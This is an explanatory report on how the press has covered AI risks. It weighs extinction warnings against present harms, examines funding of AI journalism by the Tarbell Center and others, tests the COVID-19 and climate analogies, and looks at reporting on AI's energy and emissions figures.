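Campaigners have found that extinction is not especially effective as a message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern rose when the subject was closer to home, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. They wanted to mobilise the public and concluded that campaigns built on existential risk had not done so for long. This fits the ratings in the Zurich experiments and makes it harder to believe that extinction warnings easily displace people's other worries.

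Some writers go further and argue that worries about AI reinforce each other. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes this view and cites Hoes and Gilardi as proof. Their first experiment gives it some support, since extinction headlines led participants to see AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. The effect was weaker in their third experiment.

### Lawmakers' time and research money

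The evidence on the other two versions is older and rougher. In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the existential-risk camp, collected several indicators from the months after the extinction statement.

On policy, Grunewald pointed to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, one of the researchers behind *Gender Shades*, called it "quite comprehensive". But Grunewald accepted that the AI Safety Summit Britain held days later was some evidence of crowding out. Three of its four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said this was because other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

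The grant records showed no sudden loss of funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, and $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms.

Grunewald also fitted a simple statistical model to Google searches. More interest in existential risk was associated with more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and less in copyright. The estimate for "algorithmic bias" was a small increase, not clearly different from zero. The estimate for "AI ethics" was a very small decrease, which he left out of his summary.

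None of this is strong evidence, as Grunewald acknowledged. The search model assumed that no hidden factor affected both subjects, which is hard to believe in the year when ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything about AI. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some may have decided before the warnings appeared. A few months is also too short to reveal a gradual change in priorities. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so it indicates official attention only in 2023.

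Extinction coverage seems to have won some official attention. A Tarbell Center employee writes in *The Case for Journalism on AI* that Ian Hogarth's Financial Times essay on "God-like AI" reportedly helped create support for Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. But the House of Lords warned that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The problems it listed included cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material and disinformation, so even a government that took this advice could have neglected biased software.

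Later research has not settled the dispute. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, treats the Zurich experiments as evidence that extinction warnings do not distract individuals from other AI harms, but lists the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

### Do AI companies gain from the warnings?

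Many critics also think somebody benefits from the distraction, and Hanna and Emily Bender argue that the companies do. In their account, the idea that a firm's product might destroy the world makes it seem very powerful, which impresses investors and customers. Meanwhile, the public argues about a hypothetical machine instead of how the firm treats workers or uses electricity. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the argument to countries, claiming that wealthy countries' talk of existential risk attracts investment while poorer countries bear the costs.

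*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides this reasoning into two steps. The first is that the warnings increase hype and investment, and the second is that the hype stops people from dealing with present harms. A simpler explanation for the first step, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made people worry. The paper also argues that extra investment doesn't necessarily prevent anyone from tackling bias. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well draw attention away from current harms.

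It also argues that companies show considerable concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, and that OpenAI's restrictive agreements seemed designed to limit discussion of every kind of harm. A company that wanted news coverage of extinction risk would have had less reason to restrict criticism so broadly.

AI companies have been inconsistent about regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that he favoured a licensing agency for powerful AI, and two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. That fits the suspicion that big firms wanted rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. But in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to SB 1047, a California bill aimed at catastrophic harm from AI, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

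This counts against the idea that companies use the warnings to obtain regulation. It counts less against the idea that they use the warnings as advertising, because a company can benefit from a vague reputation for dangerous power and still fight any particular rule. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have been content with that reputation. In 2026 it bought TBPN, a daily technology show, reportedly for the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, and Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026) treated the purchase as a sign of the industry's poor public image.

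### The case against the donors

Nirit Weiss-Blatt emphasises the role of the donors who fund the warnings. Many belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its members often rank AI among the gravest dangers. She argues that these donors paid for the research centres, campaign groups and training programmes that supply journalists with experts and open letters, and that reporters rarely mentioned this funding.

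The largest donor is Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. It distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also supported the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement that Moskovitz signed. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, cites a 2023 Politico report that a group Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" was paying for fellows who worked on AI in Senate Democratic offices.

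The funding is real and helps to explain why campaigners were so well organised in 2023, but it explains less about why editors responded. Geoffrey Hinton got front-page coverage because he left Google, and Elon Musk made the pause letter famous without needing a donor.

The two accounts overlap at Anthropic, the AI company that talks most about safety. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article about AI journalism grants, calls Moskovitz a major shareholder who would gain from regulation that protects Anthropic from competitors. If so, he could both sincerely fear AI and have a financial interest in how governments respond to it.

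Neither account can show that a warning is false. Hinton could be right about AI even if his fears helped to sell it, and who paid for an audit doesn't change whether a hiring tool is biased. The critics have interests too. Hanna's institute depends on foundations that support work on current harms, Weiss-Blatt was promoting a book, and David Sacks, the Trump adviser, is a technology investor. A motive is a good reason to check whether the claim itself is true, and reporters in 2023 could have done more of that.

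*Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a reason to examine extinction warnings even from interested parties, but it doesn't establish how much news coverage they deserve.

### The Tarbell Center

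The dispute over donors spread to journalism because of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that pays reporters to cover AI. Opponents say donors are buying news coverage through the center. The center says it supports independent reporting that newsrooms can no longer afford.

According to Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, Tarbell received almost $26 million between 2022 and 2026.

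| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven others | About $39,000 | 0.2% |

Because the database covers AI safety grants, it could miss donors from outside that field. Even so, Tarbell clearly relies on one foundation.

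The main programme is a one-year fellowship. Fellows train for three months and then report for a newsroom for nine, on salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Host newsrooms have included Time, CBS News and MIT Technology Review. Tarbell also gives individual journalists grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for specific stories, according to Roush (2026) in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*.

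In October 2026 the center added a fund for whole newsrooms and media ventures, worth at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, called the center "close to the AI safety movement". The first recipients were an investigative team at NPR, which received $250,000, and Machine Gods, a video show by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, which received $480,000. Roose wrote the 2023 column about the chatbot Sydney.

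These sums matter because so few reporters specialise in AI. *The Case for Journalism on AI* cites an estimate that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered the subject full-time in early 2025. The estimate comes from Shakeel Hashim, who edits Tarbell's publication, Transformer. It looks low, and it excludes Tarbell's fellows, but if it was even roughly right, that year's 16 fellows were a large addition.

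#### The rules and the complaints

Cillian Crosson, the center's executive director, told Tani that a "strict firewall" separates its funding from what fellows write, and that the center never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Fellows work under their host newsroom's editors. Tarbell chooses them for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

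In late 2025, OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about a fellow's report that the company was making legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. OpenAI objected that Tarbell paid the reporter and that one of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. According to Tani, the company did not object to the reporting itself. NBC added a disclosure.

The disclosure was reasonable because readers had a right to know about the connection, but the connection was weak. The Future of Life Institute supplied less than 1% of Tarbell's recorded funding. Its grant page, *Tarbell* (2025), lists the $150,000 under reporting grants for established journalists, a different programme from the fellowship.

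Dossier's article is partisan and calls the center a "fear factory", but it makes a better objection. A rule against interfering with stories doesn't remove the influence Tarbell has by choosing which journalists and stories to fund. A panel judges the applications for reporting grants, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. Creative Writing News' *The Tarbell AI Reporting Grants* lists Hashim and Casey Newton among the judges for a round in early 2026. Newton's show later received money from the separate newsroom fund. This isn't evidence of wrongdoing, but it does show a small professional circle.

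Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) says its editors believe AI may be about to reshape society and could pose large risks, and that they cover the subject "through that lens". They also promise to publish opposing views and disclose links to funders. The fellows' host newsrooms have not committed to any such point of view.

Tani thought fellows had produced newsworthy work, some of it favourable to AI or critical of Anthropic. But he advised editors to think carefully before accepting reporters from an organisation with an ideological position. His employer, Semafor, had briefly taken on a fellow and ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

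#### What the grantees cover

The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and, despite its hostile conclusion, found a wide range of subjects. Safety and regulation were among the most frequent, but the fellows also covered chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, data security, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres. This range is evidence against the claim that donors were paying for extinction coverage to the exclusion of everything else. The newspaper treated all of these subjects as concerns that suited the donors, but bias and energy use are what critics such as Hanna and Bender want reporters to cover.

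The review gave no totals, so there could be a few articles on bias and dozens on runaway machines. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists Tarbell's priorities for the new fund, which include investigations of leading AI companies, lobbying, policy, incidents, China and jobs. Neither algorithmic bias nor environmental costs are on the list. However, the early 2026 round did include AI's environmental footprint as a suggested story, and an investigation of a company or its lobbying could cover a data centre or a biased product.

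Tarbell cannot explain much of the 2023 coverage because it launched in 2022 and had only seven fellows in 2024. Its influence on later coverage is an open question. Researchers could test it by comparing fellows' articles with their colleagues', and each newsroom's AI coverage before a fellow arrived with its coverage afterward.

### Other people who pay for AI journalism

Donors on the other side of the argument also pay reporters. The Ford Foundation gave the Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that funds journalism, $525,000 to help train 1,000 journalists. The foundation's stated purpose, in *Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting*, was to turn policy debate towards "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". This is as clear an attempt to change what AI reporters cover as anything in Tarbell's published priorities.

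The Pulitzer Center also runs fellowships of up to $25,000 for reporters who investigate how companies and governments use AI. The 35 fellows in the first four groups reported from 29 countries on subjects including welfare systems and the environmental effects of data centres, according to the Center's *AI Accountability Network*. Its 2026 announcement of nine more fellows, *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, accused big technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and promoting extinction narratives.

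Technology companies give money to newsrooms, but the known grants have little to do with extinction. Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to fund four local newsrooms run by Axios. In July 2026 OpenAI promised another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits for its technology, to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. An OpenAI executive said in Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) that such partnerships show how the technology can benefit society. That is closer to ordinary public relations than to spreading fear, although a newsroom that depends on OpenAI might hesitate to investigate it on any subject, including bias or electricity use.

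All of them should meet the same test: readers know who paid, and editors can publish a story the donor dislikes.

### Present and future harms may share causes

Some researchers reject the choice between present and future harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that systems already in use can increase other existential risks, even if nobody builds a superintelligence. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods made people distrust public health advice, a dangerous pandemic would be harder to contain. A newspaper could therefore cover an existing harm and an existential risk in the same article.

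The two kinds of harm can also have similar causes, such as companies that release products too early, keep test results secret and face little outside inspection. A law that opened large models to independent auditors could help uncover both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. Building fewer enormous models would please both people who fear losing control of AI and those who object to its electricity use.

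But the overlap has limits. COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica investigated, was based on a questionnaire. A law that applied only to the most powerful AI models would not have covered it, and a reporter who covered only the companies that make those models would have missed it.

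## The comparison with COVID-19, 2023 to 2026

Some writers who want people to take warnings about AI seriously remind readers of early 2020, when a few people raised the alarm about COVID-19 and many journalists advised calm. Within weeks, governments were closing schools and borders. If editors later decided that they had dismissed strange warnings too quickly, that would help explain why extinction warnings were so prominent in 2023. That year's extinction statement mentioned pandemics, but only as another danger of similar importance.

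### What Klein and Shumer compared

Ezra Klein, an opinion columnist at the New York Times, compared AI to COVID-19 on 12 March 2023, ten days before the date on the pause letter. In *This Changes Everything*, Klein (2023) recalled the weeks when lockdowns were clearly coming but life went on as normal, and anyone who told relatives to stock up on toilet paper sounded "like a loon". Governments could not change policy as fast as the virus spread, and he thought the rush had done lasting political and social damage. He expected AI to put the same strain on governments.

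As part of his case, Klein cited a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10%. He concluded that society had to adapt faster or agree to slow AI down. He also listed possible and present harms, including predictive policing and the use of AI in sentencing, where the COMPAS risk score is used, but he thought these too obvious to prepare anyone for what was coming. Critics could fairly cite his column as an example of coverage that focuses on future harms and gives existing ones only a sentence.

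Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, published the essay "Something Big Is Happening" on his blog on 9 February 2026. Two days later, Fortune ran a shortened version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), in which he asked readers to think back to February 2020. He wrote that AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. He said he had been giving friends and family a polite version of his views because the honest one made him sound as if he had lost his mind.

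He wrote about jobs, and cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He advised readers to build up savings, avoid new debt and pay $20 a month for a good chatbot. He doesn't mention extinction in the Fortune version.

| | Klein, March 2023 | Shumer, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The virus multiplied faster than policy could change | The world changed in about three weeks |
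| Official delay | Central to the comparison | Barely present, since his advice is for individuals |
| Embarrassment of warning early | Yes | Yes |
| Main danger | Systems that nobody understands or controls, possibly extinction | Loss of office jobs |
| Remedy | Adapt faster, or slow AI down by agreement | Learn to use AI and save money |

*Something Big Is Happening* (Losey, 2026), a reply that borrowed the title of Shumer's essay, reported that the original drew more than 80 million views on the social network X within days, though not every view means that someone read it. *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), a New York magazine interview, put the figure at 73 million three days after the essay appeared and warned that X's numbers are not always reliable. In *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future*, Malik (2026) doubted that many people had finished the essay's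 5,000 words. Shumer told New York magazine that he had written it for his parents, with help from AI.

The essay also gave newsrooms an easy reason to publish more articles. According to Malik, Fortune's editor-in-chief welcomed it, and a day later the magazine's Jeremy Kahn called it fear-mongering. Sharon Goldman, a Fortune reporter to whom Shumer had pitched the essay in advance, wrote that she was glad she had not read a draft. Fortune ran another rebuttal the following week. A newsroom can publish many such pieces without finding out whether anyone has lost a job. The most widely seen COVID-19 comparison is therefore weak evidence about the appetite for extinction coverage, although a careless count of alarming AI stories would include it.

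### How the press covered the virus in early 2020

The comparison depends on the idea that journalists missed the pandemic, and critics have collected many headlines to support it. *Wrong From the Start* (2021), a list by the conservative site PJ Media, includes BuzzFeed's advice of 28 January 2020 to worry about the flu instead. City Journal, another conservative outlet, complained that the American media first treated the virus as a "nonevent". Vox tweeted on 31 January that the virus would not become a deadly pandemic and deleted the tweet in March, the Washington Examiner reported. The Bulwark's *The Media Is Not the Problem with COVID-19* objected that critics were sharing a cropped version of a longer message. Sunday political television shows often failed to raise the virus with Democratic presidential candidates, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

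But the virus received plenty of coverage. On 2 February the New York Times reported that many leading experts expected a pandemic. Even PJ Media's list quotes a journalism professor telling Time magazine on 7 February that he was amazed by "the intensity of the coverage". The stronger complaint is about framing, because in many of these stories journalists told readers how worried to be and got it wrong. Vox did better within a week of its tweet, when its reporter Kelsey Piper wrote on 6 February that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but still possible, and that nobody knew enough to reassure the public.

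Forecasters with excellent records also misjudged the danger. In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Slate Star Codex, 2020), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander noted that a group of them was asked on 20 February whether there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later. They gave it a 3% chance, and it happened. Alexander therefore blamed journalists for treating "probably not" as a reason to do nothing, rather than for failing to predict the pandemic.

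Stover (2020) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the biggest mistake in pandemic coverage was to concentrate on President Trump, and on what he said rather than what he did. An editor who took that lesson would be warier of statements by powerful people, and so less inclined to put an AI extinction warning on the front page just because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed it.

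### Did the pandemic change how journalists judge AI?

Very few journalists have said on record that it did. The closest case is the British science writer Tom Chivers, who reviewed his own work for UnHerd in April 2020. His first article on the virus, published that January, was headlined "China's coronavirus will not be the next Black Death". He admitted that the headline, though true, committed him to almost nothing, and that he had not urged anyone to prepare.

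Chivers thought the incentives were partly to blame. In his view, a reporter who keeps writing about dangers that have a 10% chance of happening will usually see nothing happen and look alarmist, so it is safer to repeat what sensible people are already saying. He promised to make predictions precise enough to be proved wrong, and ended with three.

That article doesn't mention AI. A year later, Chivers (2021) called the pandemic an "obvious corrective" to the habit of treating unlikely disasters as science fiction. But before the pandemic he had published a book about a Bay Area community whose members feared advanced AI, so COVID-19 cannot have started his interest in the subject, though it may have strengthened a view he already held.

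Klein is the other plausible case. In 2020 he devoted a Vox podcast episode, *What should the media learn from coronavirus?*, to a question he said he and other journalists were often discussing. In a 2023 column he used the pandemic to explain AI to his readers. But he traces his concern there to conversations with AI researchers since he moved to the Bay Area in 2018, and he never says that the press's mistakes in 2020 changed his mind.

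Journalists have usually given reasons other than the comparison with COVID-19 for taking the warnings seriously. In March 2025 Klein urged readers to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match or exceed people at any cognitive task. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he said people from AI laboratories and government kept telling him it was close. Kevin Roose and Casey Newton made similar appeals. In the same article the critic Max Read replied that journalists had not been underestimating AI, and that the leading technology columnists were plainly not sceptics. *Why I'm having trouble covering AI*, from Newton's newsletter Platformer, suggests that a reporter's approach depends on whether they believe Geoffrey Hinton or a more optimistic pioneer, Jürgen Schmidhuber.

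A published comparison between AI and COVID-19 shows how a writer chose to explain a danger. To show that the pandemic caused an editorial decision, researchers would need evidence from inside a newsroom, such as a memo or an editor's account of why a story led the front page. They could also check whether outlets that played down the virus later gave AI warnings more space than other outlets did. No study of either kind seems to exist.

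### Counting the apocalypse

Two scholars writing in The Conversation collected every New York Times, Wall Street Journal and Washington Post article from 1980 to 2023 that contained "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic". After removing articles about religion and entertainment, they had 9,380 that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI.

Until the end of the Cold War, articles linked the apocalypse to nuclear war more than to any other threat. By the 1990s disease and climate, at roughly equal levels, had both overtaken it, and environmental fears dominated the 2000s and 2010s. COVID-19 then caused a spike in articles linking disease to the apocalypse, with almost three times as many in the first four years of the 2020s as in the whole of the 2010s, or about seven times as many per year. AI was almost absent from articles about the apocalypse until 2015, but in 2023 it appeared in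 more of them than nuclear war for the first time.

This supports the view that AI became a much more prominent fear in 2023. It doesn't show that AI had overtaken climate change or disease, or that the pandemic made newspapers more willing to print AI warnings. ChatGPT's release would explain the timing just as well as the pandemic. The search is also so loose that its AI count would include articles predicting a "jobs apocalypse" or making fun of the idea that machines will kill everyone.

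Articles about disease increased while COVID-19 was killing people, whereas apocalyptic language about AI appeared when extinction was still only a warning. The scholars treat coverage as a measure of public fears, citing research suggesting that the media follow public opinion more than they lead it. On that view, editors were responding to an anxious public as well as alarming it.

### A rule for unlikely disasters

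Alexander asked why, if experts had put the chance of a devastating pandemic at 10%, that figure was not the headline. Chivers made the same point by multiplying likelihood by impact, which makes a 10% chance of ten deaths as worrying as one certain death. Their argument implies that editors should consider both the likelihood and the impact of a risk when deciding how prominently to cover it.

Let p be the probability that a warning is right. F is the cost of a false alarm, such as needless fear and lost trust. M is the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that prominent coverage would have helped to prevent. An editor who leads with the warning has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and one who buries it has an expected loss of p × M. Leading with it is the better choice when

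p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(F + M)

If F is 1 and M is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A warning with a 10% chance of being right is well above that, since burying it has an expected loss of 5, compared with 0.9 for leading with it.

| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Cover prominently if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

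Shumer defended his essay with an informal version of this argument. In *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him write it*, he argued that even a 20% chance would mean people deserved to know and prepare. The 10% in Klein's column is also above the 2% threshold.

M is easy to overestimate because it includes only the harm that coverage could have prevented. Prominent coverage in February 2020 might have led people to cancel a trip or a conference, but it would not have stopped the virus. If it could have prevented only a tenth of the harm, M would fall from 50 to 5 and the threshold would rise to about 17%. It is even less clear how much prominent coverage would help prevent extinction.

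The rule would also put many other disasters on the front page. If human extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, the threshold is close to zero, and asteroids, engineered viruses and accidental nuclear war all qualify. Suppose an editor leads with 20 unrelated warnings in a year, each with a 3% chance of being right. All 20 pass the 2% threshold, but the chance that none of them comes true is 0.97^20, or 54%. Readers would start to ignore the newspaper, which would make each further false alarm more harmful. If that raised F from 1 to 5, the threshold would be 9% and none of the 20 would pass.

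The rule also gives editors no reason to neglect existing harms. When a harm has already happened, p is 1, which is above the threshold whenever missing it would do any harm. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because of a bad face-recognition match. An editor who followed the rule consistently would cover both Williams and Hinton prominently. An editor with room for only one would need a further principle to choose between them, and ranking stories by p × M would always put extinction first if its M were large enough.

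It is also hard to estimate p. The Spectator compared putting numbers on one-off catastrophes to "blindfold darts", since nobody agrees on how to calculate them. The 10% in the 2022 survey is a median of opinions, not an observed frequency. Alexander's advice that reporters ask experts how confident they are, as a percentage, is still useful despite this objection, even if the number never appears in the article. In May 2023 reporters could have asked everyone who signed the extinction statement, and the range of answers would itself have been news.

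### Where the comparison breaks down

A reporter covering the virus had figures to cite. On 6 February 2020 Piper could cite 24,324 reported cases in China, of which 3,887 were new that day. At that daily growth rate of 19%, cases would double about every four days. She could also explain that the total was probably too low because hospitals in Wuhan were too overwhelmed to test everyone. Doctors already knew how respiratory viruses spread and kill.

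AI extinction risk has no equivalent of the daily COVID-19 counts. Researchers can measure how fast AI systems are improving, and Shumer could describe software that a model had built and tested while he was away from his desk. But predicting human extinction from this evidence requires an argument about what much more capable systems would do, which experts dispute. The warning could still be true, but reporters have much less to check than they did with COVID-19.

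Several critics of Shumer argued that technology spreads differently from disease. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, pointed out that a virus spreads regardless of institutions, while the spread of AI depends on markets, regulation, procurement and legal liability. Il Sole 24 Ore's *'Something big is happening on Ai, like Covid'. The post goes viral* reported similar doubts about how quickly banks, hospitals and law firms could adopt AI.

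John Coogan, a host of TBPN, the technology show that OpenAI bought in 2026, also expected bottlenecks and time to adjust. In *AI Is Not Covid*, he added that almost anyone could catch the virus, but a surgeon's patients will still want a human to operate. He thought people whose jobs were several steps removed from software had no reason to make drastic changes yet.

These are good objections to a forecast that office jobs will disappear within a few years. They are weaker against extinction warnings, many of which concern a system that acts without anyone's permission and so would not depend on organizations deciding to buy it. Coogan's mathematical objection to the analogy is weaker still. He pointed out that infections follow a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off as the virus runs out of people to infect. But the early part of a logistic curve is almost identical to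 exponential growth, and with 24,000 cases in a world of eight billion people, infections could still multiply many times before leveling off.

Some readers remember the pandemic mainly for the restrictions. Chilson and Frazier (2026), rebutting Shumer in Fortune, argued that the panic of 2020 was badly judged even for a real pandemic. They want fewer legal limits on AI, and they complained that opening an essay with a disease that killed millions was bound to frighten people and push legislators towards regulation. For readers who share their view of 2020, the comparison is a reason not to listen to alarms.

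People also remember warnings better when they come true. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci urged Americans to prepare for the coronavirus in February 2020, and was rightly praised for it. In 2014 she had given a very similar warning about Ebola, quoting an official projection that there could be a million cases within months, but there were about 30,000. Alexander, who tells both stories, argues in her defence that she was describing a possibility and that such warnings may have helped to contain Ebola. That is reasonable, but it makes her record hard to judge, because a warning that does not come true can always be counted as a success.

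The same problem affects the claim that people who worry about AI were unusually early to worry about COVID-19. Chivers credited the Bay Area bloggers he followed with taking the virus seriously weeks before most people, but conceded that he might be picking out the ones who turned out to be right. By 25 February 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was warning that disruption to daily life might be severe. Being right about a virus is also limited evidence of being right about AI, because the two require different knowledge.

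### The rival comparison with climate change

Shakeel Hashim, then grants director at the donor-funded Tarbell Center, used climate change as a slower precedent in *The media reckons with AGI*, a December 2024 prediction for Nieman Lab. In 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that man-made climate change was real and potentially catastrophic. Hashim argued that journalists then gave the two sides equal weight for decades despite the scientific consensus, and that the delay led the public and politicians to take the problem less seriously than they should have. He feared that newsrooms were repeating the mistake by dismissing AGI.

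This comparison suits a technology that spreads through institutions better than the one with COVID-19 does. It also has different implications for editors. They would put a pandemic warning on the front page this week, but Hashim describes a failure to report steadily over many years, which takes specialist journalists and money. His employer, Tarbell, provides both, so he was recommending more of the work it already funds.

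The comparison with climate change is weakest on scientific consensus. Climate scientists had a physical mechanism and temperature records, and their agreement grew as evidence accumulated, so giving deniers equal space misrepresented the science. AI researchers disagree much more widely about extinction, so a reporter who quotes both sides describes the dispute accurately. Hashim's case is stronger for AGI itself, since AI companies are trying to build it, whatever the outcome.

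Catastrophic risk was only one of the subjects he asked newsrooms to cover. His list also included the use and abuse of AI by the police and the military, and AI's effects on inequality. A newsroom that followed his advice would cover some of the subjects that critics of extinction coverage say the press neglects.

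## Energy, water and data centres in the news, 2019 to 2026

AI's effect on the climate reached the news in June 2019 through a comparison that reporters still repeat. An MIT Technology Review headline equated the emissions from training one AI model with the lifetime emissions of five cars, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Training of AI models contributes to carbon emissions* (2019). New Scientist, in *Creating an AI can be five times worse for the planet* (2019), and TechRadar ran versions of the same story. The number came from a study, but it described something much rarer than training a single model.

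### What "five cars" measured

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the emissions from training several programs that process language. They ran the programs for up to a day and recorded how much power the chips drew. Then they took the full training times from the developers' own papers and used this formula:

emissions in pounds = 0.954 × 1.58 × power in kilowatts × hours

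Multiplying by 1.58 adds the electricity that an average data centre uses for cooling and other overheads. Multiplying by 0.954 converts kilowatt-hours of average American electricity into pounds of carbon dioxide. For Transformer (big), an early version of the design behind today's chatbots, eight chips together drew about 1.5 kilowatts for 84 hours, which gives 192 pounds of carbon dioxide.

The figure in the headlines came from a different line of the table, an estimate of the emissions from a neural architecture search. In this kind of search, software tries many designs for a model to find a better one. The search would have taken 274,120 hours on the same eight chips.

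| Activity | Carbon dioxide (pounds) |
|---|---|
| Training Transformer (big) once | 192 |
| One passenger flying between New York and San Francisco | 1,984 |
| An average car over its lifetime, including fuel | 126,000 |
| The architecture search | 626,155 |

The search's estimated emissions equal the lifetime emissions of five cars, or those of about 3,260 ordinary training runs. Reporters could easily have mistaken the search for an ordinary training run, because the paper's table listed it under the heading "Training one model". *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces the misunderstanding to a tweet in which one of the 2019 paper's authors shared that table. Emma Strubell co-wrote both papers.

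Even for the search, the estimate was much too high. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) recalculated it from Google's records as 3.2 tonnes instead of 284, or about one eighteenth of a car's lifetime emissions. Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size tests, but Google's researchers had tried out the designs on a small practice task. Google's chips and data centres were also more efficient than average. Most of the team worked for Google, which had an obvious interest in a low number, but only Google had the records.

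Patterson and colleagues also complained that the press had attributed the footprint of the whole search to one model, even though developers can reuse the result many times. They compared this to counting the computer simulations used to design a light bulb as part of the footprint of every bulb.

Training emissions rose as models grew. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, emitted an estimated 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, nearly as much as ten cars emit over their lifetimes. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, according to Luccioni and colleagues, which equals about 200 cars. The headline figure of five cars, which greatly overstated the emissions from training an ordinary model in 2019, is far too low for the largest models of 2024.

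*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), a Google-led paper, calculated that better designs, chips and data centres could cut the emissions from training a model of a given quality 65-fold. This is compatible with Meta's much bigger total, because a developer can use these efficiency gains to train a larger model.

### Few figures and few news pegs

Environmental costs appeared in only 1.86% of the articles about AI's harms that Allaham and colleagues collected for 2022 to 2024. One reason is that reporters had little information. Luccioni and colleagues checked 754 notable AI models from 2010 to early 2025 and found that direct disclosure of energy use or emissions peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, then fell sharply as companies turned research into commercial products. In May 2025, models with no environmental disclosure of any kind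 handled 84% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many language models. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) found that it was still nearly impossible for users to make an informed choice of an efficient model.

Local figures could be just as hard to get. According to WIRED (2025), a city in Oregon fought The Oregonian newspaper for months in 2022 to avoid revealing how much water a Google data centre used, calling the number a "trade secret". Google began publishing water figures for its data centres after the lawsuit. Many companies use nondisclosure agreements to keep even basic facts about a project from the public.

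The harm is also hard to portray. ProPublica could print the names and photographs of two people whom a risk score had misjudged, but no reporter can trace a flooded home to one data centre's emissions, which mix with everyone else's. Few readers know whether 1,287 megawatt-hours, the electricity used to train GPT-3, is a lot, so writers use comparisons with cars, light bulbs and bottles of water, and tend to leave out the conditions attached to the original number.

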